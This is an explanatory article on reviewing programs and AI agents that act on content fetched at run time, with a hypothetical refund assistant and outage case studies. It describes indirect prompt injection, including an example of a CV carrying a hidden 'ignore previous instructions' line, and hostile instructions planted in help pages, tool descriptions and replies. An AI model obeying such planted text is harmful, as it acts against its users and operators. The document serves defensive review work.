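# Reviewing software and AI systems whose behaviour depends on content fetched at run time

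## What is fixed at review time and what is decided later

Software reviewers examine a program before people depend on it. For example, an app store operator checks a browser extension before listing it, and a security team checks an AI system before connecting it to customers' accounts. The reviewer receives a fixed artifact, which may be source code, a package, or a language model with its prompt and tools. But people want the reviewer to judge how the artifact will behave later, when it is in use.

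Many programs do not carry all of that behaviour with them. They download a settings file, look up a web page or query another company's server, and what they do next depends on the reply. A program's external state is everything outside the artifact that the program reads while running and that can change after the review. Fetched content is the particular piece of external state that the program reads in one run. A small formula keeps these things apart:

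B = f(a, x, e_t)

B is the behaviour, a is the artifact, x is the user's input, and e_t is the external state at time t. The function f represents running the artifact on that input in that external state. Language models usually generate output partly at random, so for them B is a probability distribution over behaviours. The reviewer has a, can try any x they think of, and has at most e_0, the external state on the day of the review. When users later run the artifact, its behaviour depends on the external state at that time.

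Even e_0 is often incomplete. Google's *Firebase Remote Config*, a service for changing an app's behaviour without an app update, lets a developer override the app's built-in settings for all users or only for some segments. A reviewer may therefore fetch different settings from those that customers get.

Not knowing e_t matters less if the reviewer can still work out what the program would do with it. If a program reads one number from outside and compares a price with it, the reviewer can tell from the code what happens for every possible number. If the program instead reads a page of English and a language model decides what to do about it, nobody can write out the cases, and this causes much of the difficulty in reviewing AI systems.

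### A refund assistant

As a hypothetical example, an online shop runs a refund assistant that consists of a language model with a prompt, some ordinary code around it, and a function for issuing refunds. It handles 10,000 requests a day. It reads its refund limit from a remote configuration file, set to $100 on the day of review. It retrieves pages from the shop's help site to answer policy questions, and it queries an outside firm's order-lookup tool to find out what a customer bought and whether the parcel came back.

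The configuration file, the help pages and the tool's replies are all external state, but they differ in who controls them, how fast they can change, and whether the system treats them as data or as instructions.

### Configuration, documents and tool replies

Remote configuration normally belongs to the people who run the program, and they use it because it is quick. *Configuration Testing* (2019) cites figures from Facebook that engineers there committed configuration changes thousands of times a day, more often than they changed code. *MobileConfig* (Guo, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Meta, Facebook's parent company, through which developers often make thousands of live changes a day to apps on billions of devices. On the server side, an update can reach more than a million of Meta's machines in seconds, according to @Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*.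 In late 2025, Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for other companies, had a global configuration system that also reached its whole fleet within seconds, with no gradual rollout. The company has since made its configuration changes safer. At the refund assistant's pace, a mistaken limit left in place for one hour would apply to more than 400 requests.

Ordinary code treats configuration as data, such as a number, a name or a switch. The data determines which parts of the code run, and a valid new value can trigger a dormant bug, which is how some large outages began. But all the possible behaviours are in the artifact, where a reviewer can find them.

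The Chrome Web Store, Google's shop for browser extensions, makes this distinction a rule. Under Google's *Additional Requirements for Manifest V3* (an extension format), a reviewer must be able to discern an extension's full functionality easily from the submitted code. The extension may fetch a configuration file that determines which features are on, as long as the logic for those features is in the package. It may not fetch a string and execute it, outside a few documented exceptions. It also may not contain an interpreter for complex commands from a remote source, "even if those commands are fetched as data". According to a reply in a developers' forum thread, *Serious Issues with MV3 Restrictions*, the reason is that extensions had abused remote code to run things the store had never reviewed.

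Whoever can edit a retrieved document controls its content. For the shop's help site, that means the shop's staff, plus customers if the pages take comments, and on the open web it means anybody. An editor can change a page at any time without a release or a version number, and the address stays the same. A conventional search box displays the page for a person to read, so the page remains data throughout, but the refund assistant passes the page to a language model, which then chooses an action.

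The firm that operates a tool controls what the tool returns. The server computes each reply when the request arrives, so two identical queries a second apart can get different answers, and the reviewer has neither the database nor the code that produced them. Many AI systems reach such tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets agents find and call tools on outside servers. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented MCP as a replacement for the custom connections that each new data source used to need.

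Under the protocol, the outside firm controls a tool's description as well as its answers, and both can change after review. In the July 2026 specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a program requests a list of tools from a server and receives each tool's name and description. The list may change over time and may depend on the caller's permissions. Servers that support change notices should send one when the list changes. A server can attach notes on how a tool behaves, but the receiving program must treat them as untrusted unless the server is trusted.

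Replies come as free text or as structured data, and a server may publish a schema that its structured replies have to match. The schema can require an order total to be a number and a delivery status to be a string, but it cannot ensure that the total is correct, and the string can hold any sentence. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that valid inputs may still carry hostile instructions in their content or formatting.

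### How a language model blurs data and instructions

The refund assistant is an agent, a word with many competing definitions. Willison (2025), in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settles on a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model requests an action, and the surrounding program runs it and adds the result to the model's input before the model chooses its next step. Each result can therefore influence every later action in the run.

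External state can also change during a task, between steps of the loop. For example, the assistant may look up an order, find no earlier refund, and issue one, even though a member of staff refunded the order by hand after the lookup. *Mind the Gap* (2025) uses an established computer security term for this, a time-of-check to time-of-use vulnerability, in which the agent reads a state in one step and acts in the next as though it had not changed.

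In a prompt injection, a model follows instructions that came from fetched content and not from its user. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter whose system scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model is supposed to treat the CV as data, but it follows the hidden line as a command. David C calls this indirect prompt injection because the attacker never has direct access to the system.

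The post's title makes a comparison with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a field meant for, say, a surname. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the database engine can never interpret the surname as a command. Processors have a similar protection. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that a computer can keep code in memory that nobody can write to, and data in memory that the processor will not execute.

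A language model has no counterpart to either. The developer's prompt, the customer's message and the help page all arrive as one sequence of text, and the model predicts what comes next. Developers do label the parts, which *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes as useful engineering practice that creates no hard security boundary. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) gives some evidence about why. The study wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags, which mark the source of a passage, such as the user or the model's own reasoning. It then measured which role the model assigned to the text internally. When the tag and the style of the writing disagreed, the assigned role followed the style. The model may therefore treat a help page written like a user's request as if it came from the user.

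Training and labelling can make a model less likely to follow such text, but they do not rule it out. An agent that acts on retrieved pages looks much like the interpreter that Google's rule for extensions forbids. The rule does not mention language models, but the concern behind it also applies to them, because the reviewer has the interpreter without the program it will run.

With skills, the same problem arises within the artifact itself. A skill is a folder of written instructions and scripts that an agent loads to do a kind of task. Agent Skills' *Specification* sets out the open format, which requires only one file of instructions and lets the author add scripts, reference documents and templates. The scripts are ordinary code, but *Authoring Agent Skills* (Destefanis, 2026) describes the instructions as inert text until a model reads them.

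*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) compared 144 commands that a live agent issued with the documents of the 39 skills it was following. The skills came from different publishers, and all had unanimously clean verdicts. Of the commands, 98.6% differed from anything written in the skill's document, though a changed file name was enough to count as a difference. A more significant result is that 34.7% had a kind of consequence that none of the document's code examples had. The sample is small and covers one model, but these were ordinary installations with no attacker involved.

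A skill can also fetch content at run time. Anthropic's *Agent Skills* warns that even a trustworthy skill can become compromised if its external dependencies change. How much this matters for the same skill folder depends on where it runs. A skill has no network access when run through Anthropic's API, but in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, it has the same access as any other program on the user's computer.

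In *Agents as Software*, Barke and Murali (2026) describe an agent's program as scattered across prompts, tools, memories, workflows and records of past runs. They add that an agent may revise its own memory, plans or instructions as it works. Memory that the agent writes after the review also counts as external state, even though no outsider changed it.

### What the refund assistant's reviewer can see

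| Part of the system | Visible at review | Not visible at review |
|---|---|---|
| Code and prompt | All of it, including whether code or only the prompt enforces the limit | Nothing, until someone issues a new version |
| Refund limit | The value $100, and how the code uses it | Every later value |
| Help pages | The pages as they read that day | Later edits and new pages |
| Order-lookup tool | The tool's description that day, and its replies to the reviewer's queries | The firm's code and records, later descriptions, all other replies |
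| Refund function | What it does with a given order and amount | Which orders and amounts the model will pass to it |

The last row differs from the others. The refund function is inside the artifact, and its code may be short and clear. But the model chooses the arguments after reading the customer's message, the help pages and the order record, so the reviewer can fully understand the function and still not know what it will pay out.

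### Four kinds of claim

A verdict such as "safe" leaves out which external state it covers. There are four ways to fill the gap.

A snapshot claim holds for e_0, the external state on the day of review. For example, with the limit at $100 and the help pages as they stood that day, the assistant refused every test request for more than $100.

A conditional claim holds as long as the fetched content meets stated conditions. Those conditions form a contract that states what the code assumes about the content, such as its type, size and range. One such claim is that no single refund exceeds $100 as long as the configuration file contains a number between 0 and 100.

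A universal claim holds whatever content is fetched. For example, no help page or tool reply can make the assistant close a customer's account, because the artifact gives it no way to do so.

A statistical claim bounds how often something fails when external state is drawn from the same distribution as the tests. Barke and Murali include the bare form in their list of specifications for agents, namely that the probability of reaching an unsafe state is at most ε. For example, a claim might state that at most one request in 1,000 ends in a wrong refund when help pages and order records are like those in the tests. At 10,000 requests a day, that bound still allows an average of ten wrong refunds a day. The bound does not cover a help page crafted by an attacker, because that page is not drawn from the test distribution.

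### What each method examines

Reviewers have three main ways to reach such claims before a system goes live. In code review, a person reads the artifact: the source, the prompt, the scripts in a skill, and the places where the program accesses external resources. Code review examines *a* in the formula.

Static analysis examines a program's possible behaviour without running it, so it can cover many values of x and e at once. Barke and Murali extend the idea from code to prompts, tool descriptions and workflows. In their example of a refund agent, an analyser would check whether any path leads to the payment step before the system has confirmed that the customer's return arrived.

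Model evaluation runs the system on chosen inputs, with chosen documents and tool replies, and scores what it does. Since the same test can give different results each time, Destefanis advises judging a skill by its pass rate over several runs, usually against a rubric because most outputs have no single correct form. Each run is one draw from B at the x and e the evaluator picked.

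## Reading the code and listing what it fetches

To review a program that depends on outside content, the reviewer first lists every place where it reads something that can change after the review. For each entry, the reviewer works out what the code requires of the content, then traces what the program does when the content doesn't meet those requirements. The reviewer needs only the artifact for this, not knowledge of what the content will later be.

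### Finding every read

In ordinary code, the reviewer searches for network requests, database queries, file reads and commands that load or start other programs. Libraries can hide these. A line that gets a setting from a configuration library looks like any other function call, so the reviewer has to open the library to learn that the value comes from a server. In a prompt, the reviewer looks for the gaps that the surrounding code fills in at run time. In a skill, web addresses and download commands may appear in the written instructions as well as in the scripts. Each of an agent's tools needs two entries in the list, one for its replies and one for its description, because an MCP server supplies both.

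The list should include any content that somebody can change without releasing a new version of the artifact. This can include content from the operator's own databases, which is easy to leave out because it seems internal.

The reviewer then records five facts about each read: its source, owner, format, rate of change and use. The owner is whoever can change the content, which may include people outside the firm that runs the server. The rate of change should include how fast a new value spreads, because if it reaches every machine in seconds, nobody has time to notice a mistake on the first few.

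How a program uses fetched content determines how much damage bad content can do. A number that is far too large looks odd if the program displays it, lets through the wrong payments if the program compares it with a price, and can crash the program if it uses the number as a position in a list. The damage from bad text depends mainly on whether the text goes to a person or to a language model that can take actions.

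### Writing down the contract

Programmers often don't write down the conditions that fetched content must meet, so the reviewer works them out from how the code uses the content. For example, a value the code divides by must not be zero, and a list the code copies into a space with room for 200 entries must have at most 200. The reviewer records each condition with the line of code that checks it, or notes that no line does.

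OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has a similar requirement in its Application Security Verification Standard. Version 4 requires positive validation of all input, which means accepting only input that fits a description of what is allowed, instead of rejecting input known to be bad. It also requires structured data to be strictly typed and match a defined schema.

A setting's type and range are often not enough, because its effect can depend on other values in the program. In *Who is in Charge here?*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) traced 705 configuration settings through the source code of ten large systems, including the MySQL database and the Apache web server. Only 237, about a third, affected the program on their own. The programs combined or compared the rest with constants in the code or with values that arise only at run time.

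Programs usually check a setting when they first read it, but a value can pass that check and still cause a crash later. In one case that Luo and colleagues describe, the HBase database had its default limit of one megabyte on a piece of data. During a recovery that involved hundreds of log files, the data exceeded the limit and the cluster crashed. Any check on the number alone would have accepted one megabyte, so the contract for this setting would have to mention the workload.

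The program also compares the refund limit with the amount of a refund, so the two numbers must be in the same unit. If the code counts refunds in dollars and somebody enters a $100 limit in cents, as 10,000, the assistant can pay out up to $10,000 at a time. The contract therefore needs to specify "a number from 0 to 100, in dollars".

### Asking what happens when the content breaks the contract

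The reviewer now goes back to each read and asks what the program does if the content is missing, malformed, oversized or hostile. Content may be missing because a server does not answer or because somebody left a field blank. Malformed content has the wrong type or structure, such as a word where the code needs a number. Oversized content has too many entries, too much text or too large a value. Hostile content comes from somebody who wants to cause harm, and it may be well formed.

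Suppose that the refund assistant enforces its limit with these lines:

```
limit = config.get("refund_limit")
if limit is not None and amount > limit:
    refuse(order)
else:
    issue_refund(order, amount)
```

The first line looks up the limit in the configuration file and returns the special value None if there is no such entry. The second line refuses a refund if there is a limit and the amount exceeds it. With the limit at $100, the code works, and every test on the day of review will pass. But if someone later renames the entry, the program finds no limit and pays refunds of any size. A reviewer who asks what happens when content is missing can find this in a minute, and should ask the developers to make the program refuse refunds when it finds no limit.

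The full inventory for the assistant looks like this:

| | Refund limit | Help pages | Order-lookup replies | Order-lookup description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Remote configuration file | The shop's help site | Outside firm's server | Outside firm's server |
| Owner | The shop's developers | The shop's staff, plus customers if pages take comments | The outside firm, plus anyone whose text it stores | The outside firm |
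| Format | One number | English text | Structured record with some free text | English text |
| Rate of change | At any time, for all requests at once | At any time, with no version number | New for every query | At any time |
| Use | Code compares the refund amount with it | Model reads it to answer policy questions | Model reads it to decide whether a refund is due | Model reads it to decide when to call the tool |
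| Contract | Present; a number from 0 to 100, in dollars | States current policy; fits the model's input; contains no instructions to the model | Concerns the right order; total in dollars; true return status; no instructions in the text fields | Describes the tool correctly; contains no other instructions |
| If missing | Code issues refunds of any amount | Model answers without the policy | Code reports a failed lookup; model may issue a refund anyway | Model may rely on the customer's word |
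| If malformed | A word in place of the number stops the request with an error | Code passes the broken text on | Code rejects a record that does not match the schema | Code passes the broken text on |
| If oversized | Code applies the higher limit | Code cuts the page short, perhaps before an exception to the policy | Code cuts long text fields short | Less room remains for the rest of the input |
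| If hostile | An intruder with access to the file can set any limit | Model may follow the page's instructions | Model may follow instructions in a text field | Model may follow the description's instructions |

The reviewer can fill in the whole refund-limit column with certainty, because ordinary code handles that value from start to finish. In the other columns, the code shows what text reaches the model, and "may" marks where the reviewer would have to test the model to learn more. Some conditions in those columns also have no practical check. For example, ordinary code cannot reliably detect whether a help page contains an instruction.

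The entries for missing content also show why a reviewer has to judge each failure in context. Some programs should carry on when a check breaks because stopping would do more harm, but a program that pays out money should usually stop.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

The same questions apply to the code behind three large outages. Missing, malformed or oversized data triggered each outage, and none involved an attacker.

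CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is security software that runs partly in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. The company regularly sends the sensor new detection rules in files called channel files, so that it can respond to new attacks without new code. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) classes these rules as configuration data.

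In February 2024, the company released a sensor version that supported a new type of rule. A definitions file declared 21 input fields for this type, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. At first the mismatch had no effect, because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value. All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard there too. The new type passed a stress test, and the first several sets of rules worked on customers' machines.

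On July 19, CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which had a specific pattern in the 21st field. A separate program, the validator, had checked both rules, but it relied on the definitions file and so also expected 21 values. On customers' machines, the sensor tried to read the 21st entry in a list of 20, which made it read memory past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

A reader of the code could have found two faults without seeing any channel file. The definitions file and the sensor differed in the number of fields, and the sensor read a list position from a fetched file without checking it against the list's length. CrowdStrike developed an automatic check for the mismatch on the day of the outage, using only information that had been in its code since February. But no reader in February could have known that an engineer would write a rule for the 21st field in July.

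The sensor was also certified through Microsoft's Windows Hardware Quality Labs programme. CrowdStrike puts each new Windows version of the sensor through the programme's tests, during which the sensor uses the current channel files. No channel file before July 19 used the 21st field. The certificate could therefore support only a snapshot claim about the rules, which was probably true when the tests ended.

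CrowdStrike's fixes covered both the code and the data. The company added the missing length check to the sensor, corrected the number of inputs, and wrote tests that put a specific pattern in every field. It also began to release new rules in stages, starting with a small share of machines.

### Google Cloud, June 2025

Google Cloud rents out computing services, and its Service Control program checks each incoming request against the customer's policies and quotas. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Google's customer Ventrata, reprints Google's full incident report on how Service Control failed.

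On May 29, 2025, Google added a new kind of quota check to Service Control. It released the code region by region, which would normally limit the damage from a fault. But the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy was present, and no such policy existed yet, so the code reached every region without that part ever running.

Two weeks later, on June 12, somebody inserted a policy with unintended blank fields. Google's database copied it around the world within seconds, because quotas apply globally. In each region, Service Control read the policy, tried to use a missing value, and crashed. It then restarted, read the same policy, and crashed again.

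The unhandled case was visible in the code from the first day. Google's report says that the new code lacked appropriate error handling, and a reviewer who checked how it handled blank fields would have found the faulty line. The reviewer could also have recorded in the inventory that new policies spread everywhere in seconds, so releasing the code region by region gave no protection against a bad policy. The reviewer could not have known that a policy with blank fields would arrive on June 12.

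The report also describes a second fault, which someone reading the code could have found by checking what happens when a source does not respond. In some of the larger regions, many copies of Service Control restarted at once and overloaded the database they all read from. The code did not make each copy wait a random, increasing length of time before trying again. Engineers switched off the faulty check everywhere within 40 minutes, but full recovery in one large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

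Google planned to improve its static analysis and tests for error handling, and to roll out global data in stages. It also decided that Service Control should "fail open", letting requests through if a check breaks. This makes sense for a quota check, where the alternative is an outage. In the refund assistant, the same choice would reproduce the fault in the refund-limit code above.

A smaller incident in an AI service followed a similar pattern. Google Cloud (2026) reported that a configuration change to a safety filter used by all its Gemini models led to errors for nearly two hours on February 27, 2026. According to its preliminary report, the change enabled a code path that "interacted poorly with specific requests". The failure therefore required both the new setting and certain requests, so testing either alone could have missed it. The report does not describe the code, so it is unclear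 whether someone reading the code would have found the fault.

### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare uses a machine learning model to estimate whether each request to a customer's website comes from a person or a program. The model bases its estimate on a list of features, which are traits of the request. Every five minutes, a database query produces a new file listing these features, and Cloudflare sends the file to all its machines. According to Cloudflare (2025), the model used about 60 features, and the software reserved memory for at most 200.

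On November 18, 2025, engineers changed the database permissions so that users could see the details of some additional tables. The query that built the feature file looked up a table's columns by the table's name, without specifying the database. After the change, it returned the columns of the underlying tables as well as the original set, which more than doubled the number of rows. The file ended up with more than 200 features. Doubling the original 60 would give only 120, and the company does not explain the rest of the growth.

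The proxy, the program that handles customers' traffic, checked the limit. But the newer of its two versions was written as if no error could occur at this point, and the program halted when one did. Visitors to customers' websites saw error pages, and most traffic took about three hours to return to normal.

The older version of the proxy kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers with rules to block bots also blocked many real visitors. A reviewer should therefore trace what a program does if it keeps running after fetching bad content, since a wrong value can spread without any error message.

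Someone reading the proxy's code could have found that a file with 201 features would halt it, and someone reading the query could have found that it didn't specify a database name. The proxy and the query were separate pieces of software, but a written contract of "at most 200 features, each listed once" would have given both readers the same condition to check. Neither reader could have known that engineers would change the database permissions that morning.

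The fault was also hard to diagnose because engineers were updating the database cluster gradually. Each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the cluster ran the query, so the network failed and recovered repeatedly, and the team at first suspected an attack. Afterwards, Cloudflare planned to check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks input from users. The four questions therefore apply to every read in an inventory, even when the owner is the reviewer's own company.

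### How often reviewers find such faults

The engineers who wrote these reports already knew which line had failed. Picking out the line in advance is harder, and few studies measure how often reviewers succeed. None of the studies below tested whether reviewers could read a program that fetches content at run time and predict which later content would break it.

The closest evidence concerns missing checks on user input. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. The researchers had planted one of two flaws in the change. In one version, the code put user input into a database command without checking it, which allows SQL injection. In the other, the code used a whole number from the user without checking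 its range, so a negative number gave the user an unfair benefit.

Fifty-two of the 80 people who received the SQL injection flaw found it, compared with only 14 of the 66 who received the missing range check. The researchers then told everyone who had missed their flaw that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and 20 more people found theirs. After this warning, 45 of the 66 had still not found the missing range check.

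Several participants said they recognised SQL injection from experience, as it has a well-known appearance. A missing check has no pattern to recognise, so the reviewer has to notice that a line is absent. The refund limit, CrowdStrike's list position and Google's blank fields all involve missing checks. Some participants who did not notice the missing range check said they had been concentrating on other aspects of the code. This is a reason to go through the questions for each read in turn, though Braz and colleagues did not test whether doing so helps.

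Reviewers tend to pay more attention to how easy code is to maintain than to what it does. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites an earlier study of more than 1,400 changes that developers made in response to reviews. Three quarters of the changes made the code easier to maintain, and a quarter concerned what the code did.

In *How does the degree of variability affect bug finding* (2016), participants looked for bugs in programs whose options include or leave out parts of the code. More options slowed them down but had little effect on whether they found the bug. They had more trouble identifying the exact combinations of options that triggered the bug than finding it, even when there were few options. This suggests that a reviewer may find it easier to spot an unhandled case than to write an exact contract.

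AI reviewers do well on a narrow version of this task. In *An Empirical Study of Foundation Models for Variability-Induced Compilation Errors*, Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's coding agent Codex, with the GPT-5.5 model, on 100 files from five established C projects. Each file had a fault that stopped the program from compiling, usually only with some option settings. For example, one option might switch on a variable whose type the program defines only if a second option is also on. The program then fails to compile when the first option is on and the second is off, but compiles in the other three combinations.

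Codex found the fault in 94 of the 100 files, including four of the five files whose faults had occurred naturally. The researchers had planted the other 95 faults. Every file contained a fault, so the result does not show how often Codex would raise a false alarm. The reviewer's task is also harder, because a remote file can contain values that nobody has listed. Developers choose the options in this test from a fixed list in the code before the program is built, and a compiler can test any combination.

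In a second test, on 5,000 short artificial programs, Gheyi and colleagues compared two ways of reporting which combinations fail. A smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, covered 29.5% of the failing combinations when it listed them one by one, and 99.4% when it gave a condition, such as "the first option is on and the second is off". They had requested only a minimal set, which may explain much of the gap. Still, a reviewer who uses a model to draft a contract has reason to ask for conditions instead of examples.

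AI reviewers have missed most known bugs in ordinary code changes. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems on 174 changes to open-source Python projects, each of which had introduced a known bug. The best systems, based on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the bugs, and newer models may do better. But the researchers had first used a model to discard any bug that a reader could not infer from the code itself. This probably removed many bugs that depend on outside data, so the benchmark provides little evidence of how well AI reviewers find them.

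*From Static to Dynamic* (2026) reports another test, which followed code through several rounds of comments and revisions. The best model reached an F1 score slightly above 0.55. F1 combines the share of defects a reviewer finds with the share of its reports that are correct, and a perfect reviewer would score 1.

For AI systems, the reviewer also has to read prompts, skills and other instructions written in plain English. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied 2,870 proposed changes to the instruction files that coding agents follow in open-source projects. In 71.9% of cases, no human or AI made a substantive comment on the instructions. More than two thirds of the changes were part of a larger change to other files, so reviewers had to divide their attention.

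The researchers then collected 1,962 concerns about instruction files, checked them by hand, and gave three AI reviewers the same changes along with the full repository. The AI reviewers raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of these concerns. The test counted only matches with the collected concerns, so their other comments may still have been useful. The AI reviewers tended to comment on structure, and missed statements that were false, unnecessary or out of date.

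Whether an instruction is out of date often depends on something outside the file. For example, one instruction file told the agent to build a program with a version of the Go programming language that did not exist when the author wrote the instruction. Yang and colleagues had switched off the AI reviewers' web access to keep them from finding the original comments, which may have made such errors harder to catch. For the refund assistant, a person should compare the prompt with the shop's current policies and with what the order-lookup tool returns, and add to the inventory any outside fact the prompt assumes.

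## Running static analysis when some values arrive later

Tracing fetched content by hand is slow, and people often overlook a missing check. Static analysis software can do much of the tracing instead. When a program reads a value that is not yet known, the analyser treats the value as if it could be anything and works out everything the program could then do.

The refund limit is an easy case, which the analyser can handle without knowing the actual value. It starts by assuming only that the limit is some number, then tracks the set of possible values through the code line by line. It reports whether any of them leads to an outcome the reviewer wants to rule out, such as a refund of more than $200.

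### Soundness and false alarms

No analyser can correctly answer a yes-or-no question about what a program does for every program, unless the answer is the same for all of them. Henry Gordon Rice published the proof in 1953, and the result is known as Rice's theorem. It doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as its length.

Suppose a program runs a calculation and pays out $1 million if the calculation ever finishes. To determine whether the program will pay, an analyser would have to determine whether the calculation will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every calculation.

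An analyser must therefore sometimes give a wrong answer or none, and its designers choose which kind of error to accept. A sound analyser never misses a behaviour of the kind it looks for. *Defensive Points-To Analysis* (2018) defines soundness as over-approximating all actual executions. At each point in the program, a sound analyser computes a set that contains every value that could arise there, and possibly others.

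The set may also contain values that never arise. *In Defense of Soundiness* (Livshits et al., 2015) explains that over-approximation keeps the analysis tractable, and that a more precise analysis produces fewer of these spurious results. If a sound analyser finds no refund above $200, none is possible, but if it finds one, the reviewer still has to check whether it is a false alarm.

Unknown inputs are a different obstacle from Rice's theorem, which applies even when the reviewer has the whole program and it reads nothing from outside. Even a two-line program can depend on an unknown input, and a more powerful analyser would still lack the missing value. No tool can determine what the assistant will refund next Tuesday if the developers can change the refund limit on Monday. But the reviewer can often ask a question that covers every possible limit, such as whether any refund can exceed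 $200, and for simple code an analyser can give an exact answer.

### Working out the refund by intervals

Many analysers describe each number by an interval, which runs from the lowest value it could have to the highest. Suppose that the assistant's code pays whatever limit it fetches:

```
amount = limit
issue_refund(order, amount)
```

The limit could be any number, so its interval runs from −∞ to ∞, and so does the interval for the amount. The analyser raises an alarm because the amount has no upper bound. The alarm is correct, since somebody could enter 10,000 in the configuration file.

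Now suppose that the developers change the first line:

```
amount = max(0, min(request, limit, 200))
```

Here, `request` is the amount that the language model asks for. The analyser works from the inside out:

```
request                               (−∞, ∞)
limit                                 (−∞, ∞)
min(request, limit, 200)              (−∞, 200]
max(0, min(request, limit, 200))      [0, 200]
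```

The smallest of three numbers cannot be larger than any of them, so the result is at most 200 even though the other two numbers have no upper bound. Taking the larger of that result and 0 then removes negative values. The amount therefore lies between $0 and $200 for every numeric limit and every numeric request. With the limit at $100, the assistant pays at most $100. If somebody enters the limit in cents by mistake, it pays at most $200 at a time.

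The word "numeric" matters because languages handle other values differently. The example is in Python, where comparing a number with a missing value or a word causes an error, so the program stops before it pays anything. In JavaScript, the equivalent line turns a missing limit into NaN ("not a number") and passes it to the refund function, so the outcome depends on how that function handles NaN. An analyser therefore has to follow the rules of the language, and the reviewer should check that its result covers missing and non-numeric values.

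The earlier version of the code, which skipped the check when the limit was missing, would fail this analysis because the analyser follows both outcomes of the test and nothing bounds the amount in that case. The reviewer can instead tell the analyser to assume the contract holds, meaning the limit is present and lies between 0 and 100. The analyser then finds that no refund exceeds $100, a result that depends on that assumption. It also finds no lower bound on the refund, so the model could request a negative one.

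Over-approximation can produce false alarms in correct code. Suppose the assistant pays part of each refund to the customer's card and the rest as a voucher. The refund amount and the card part both lie in [0, 200]. The code subtracts the card part from the amount to get the voucher, so the analyser computes the voucher's range as [0 − 200, 200 − 0], or [−200, 200]. If the code later adds the two parts together, the analyser gets [−200, 400] and warns that the refund could reach $400. The sum always equals the original amount, but the intervals do not record how the two parts depend on each other. More elaborate analysers track such relations, which takes more computation.

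Fetched lists can cause genuine alarms that look similar. If the code applies the $200 cap to each item in an order, the total has no upper bound, because the order-lookup tool can return a list of any length. The analyser computes [0, 200] after one item and [0, 400] after two, and eventually replaces the upper bound with ∞ so that it can finish. The developers can fix this by capping the total.

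Even then, the bound applies to each refund separately. At 10,000 requests a day, the assistant could pay out $2 million daily without any refund exceeding $200.

### Fetched code

This method works for the limit because the analyser has the code that uses it. Some programs also fetch code. A program may download a plug-in and load it while running, which is called dynamic loading, or it may pass text to a function such as `eval`, which runs the text as part of the program.

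If an analyser applied the same rule and assumed that the text could be anything, it would also have to assume that the program could do anything its permissions allow. It would then raise every alarm it has, for harmless and dangerous programs alike, and the reviewer would learn only that the program runs fetched code.

Most tools avoid this by giving up soundness in a few places. Livshits and colleagues coined "soundy" for analysers that over-approximate most of a language but deliberately leave out some features that experts know to be difficult. Such an analyser may treat `eval` as if it did nothing, unless it can work out the exact text in advance. Livshits and colleagues defend this compromise by arguing that many uses of static analysis can tolerate some missed behaviour. *Defensive Points-To Analysis* also lists dynamically generated and loaded code among the reasons full soundness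 is hard to achieve.

The compromise suits developers who want to find ordinary bugs in their own code. It is riskier for a reviewer who has to approve a program, because a soundy analyser can report no problems in a program that downloads a script and runs it. The reviewer should find out which features the tool ignores, search the code for them, and exclude the fetched code from any claim based on the tool's result.

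### Fetched instructions

Instructions in plain English add a second difficulty. As with fetched code, the analyser does not have the text of next month's help page, but even with the text it could not work out the consequences. A programming language has definite rules for what each line does, and an analyser can follow them for many values at once. Nobody has comparable rules for what a language model will do after reading a given sentence. A reviewer who has the model can run it on one page, but the result does not carry over soundly to other pages.

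A sound analyser must therefore assume that the model might make any tool call the surrounding program permits, with any arguments and in any sequence. For the refund assistant, it must assume that the model might request a refund of any amount on any order, as often as the loop allows.

Static analysis of the surrounding code is still useful under this assumption. It can show that the line with `min` and `max` keeps each refund between $0 and $200, even if a help page leads the model to request $5,000. But if the code leaves the model to decide who gets a refund, the analyser cannot show that refunds go only to customers who are owed one.

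The same limit applies to Barke and Murali's check for payments made before a confirmed return. The analyser can rule out such payments if ordinary code blocks payment until the confirmation arrives. If the only safeguard is an instruction in the prompt, the analyser has to treat early payment as possible, because the model may not follow the instruction.

### Scanners for agent skills

Scanners for agent skills search a package for signs of harm and are not designed to prove that harm is impossible. Researchers therefore judge them by how many harmful skills they flag and how many harmless ones they flag by mistake.

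Some scanners rely on suspicious text and structure. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) built one in *SkillsMetric* that looks for dangerous commands, statistical traces of encoded text, unusual combinations of software libraries, and differences between what a skill claims to do and what its code does. It also follows data from a source, such as a password file, to a destination, such as a web request. They tested the scanner on 2,000 benign skills and 266 malicious ones. They made most of the malicious skills by inserting attacks into benign ones.

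In about 93% of possible pairs of one malicious and one benign skill, the scanner gave the malicious skill the higher score. At the researchers' chosen threshold, it flagged 93% of the samples that stole data but only 42% of those with prompt injections. It flagged none of the 11 samples that destroyed files, because ordinary clean-up scripts use the same commands, and the commands alone don't show whether the user wants the files deleted.

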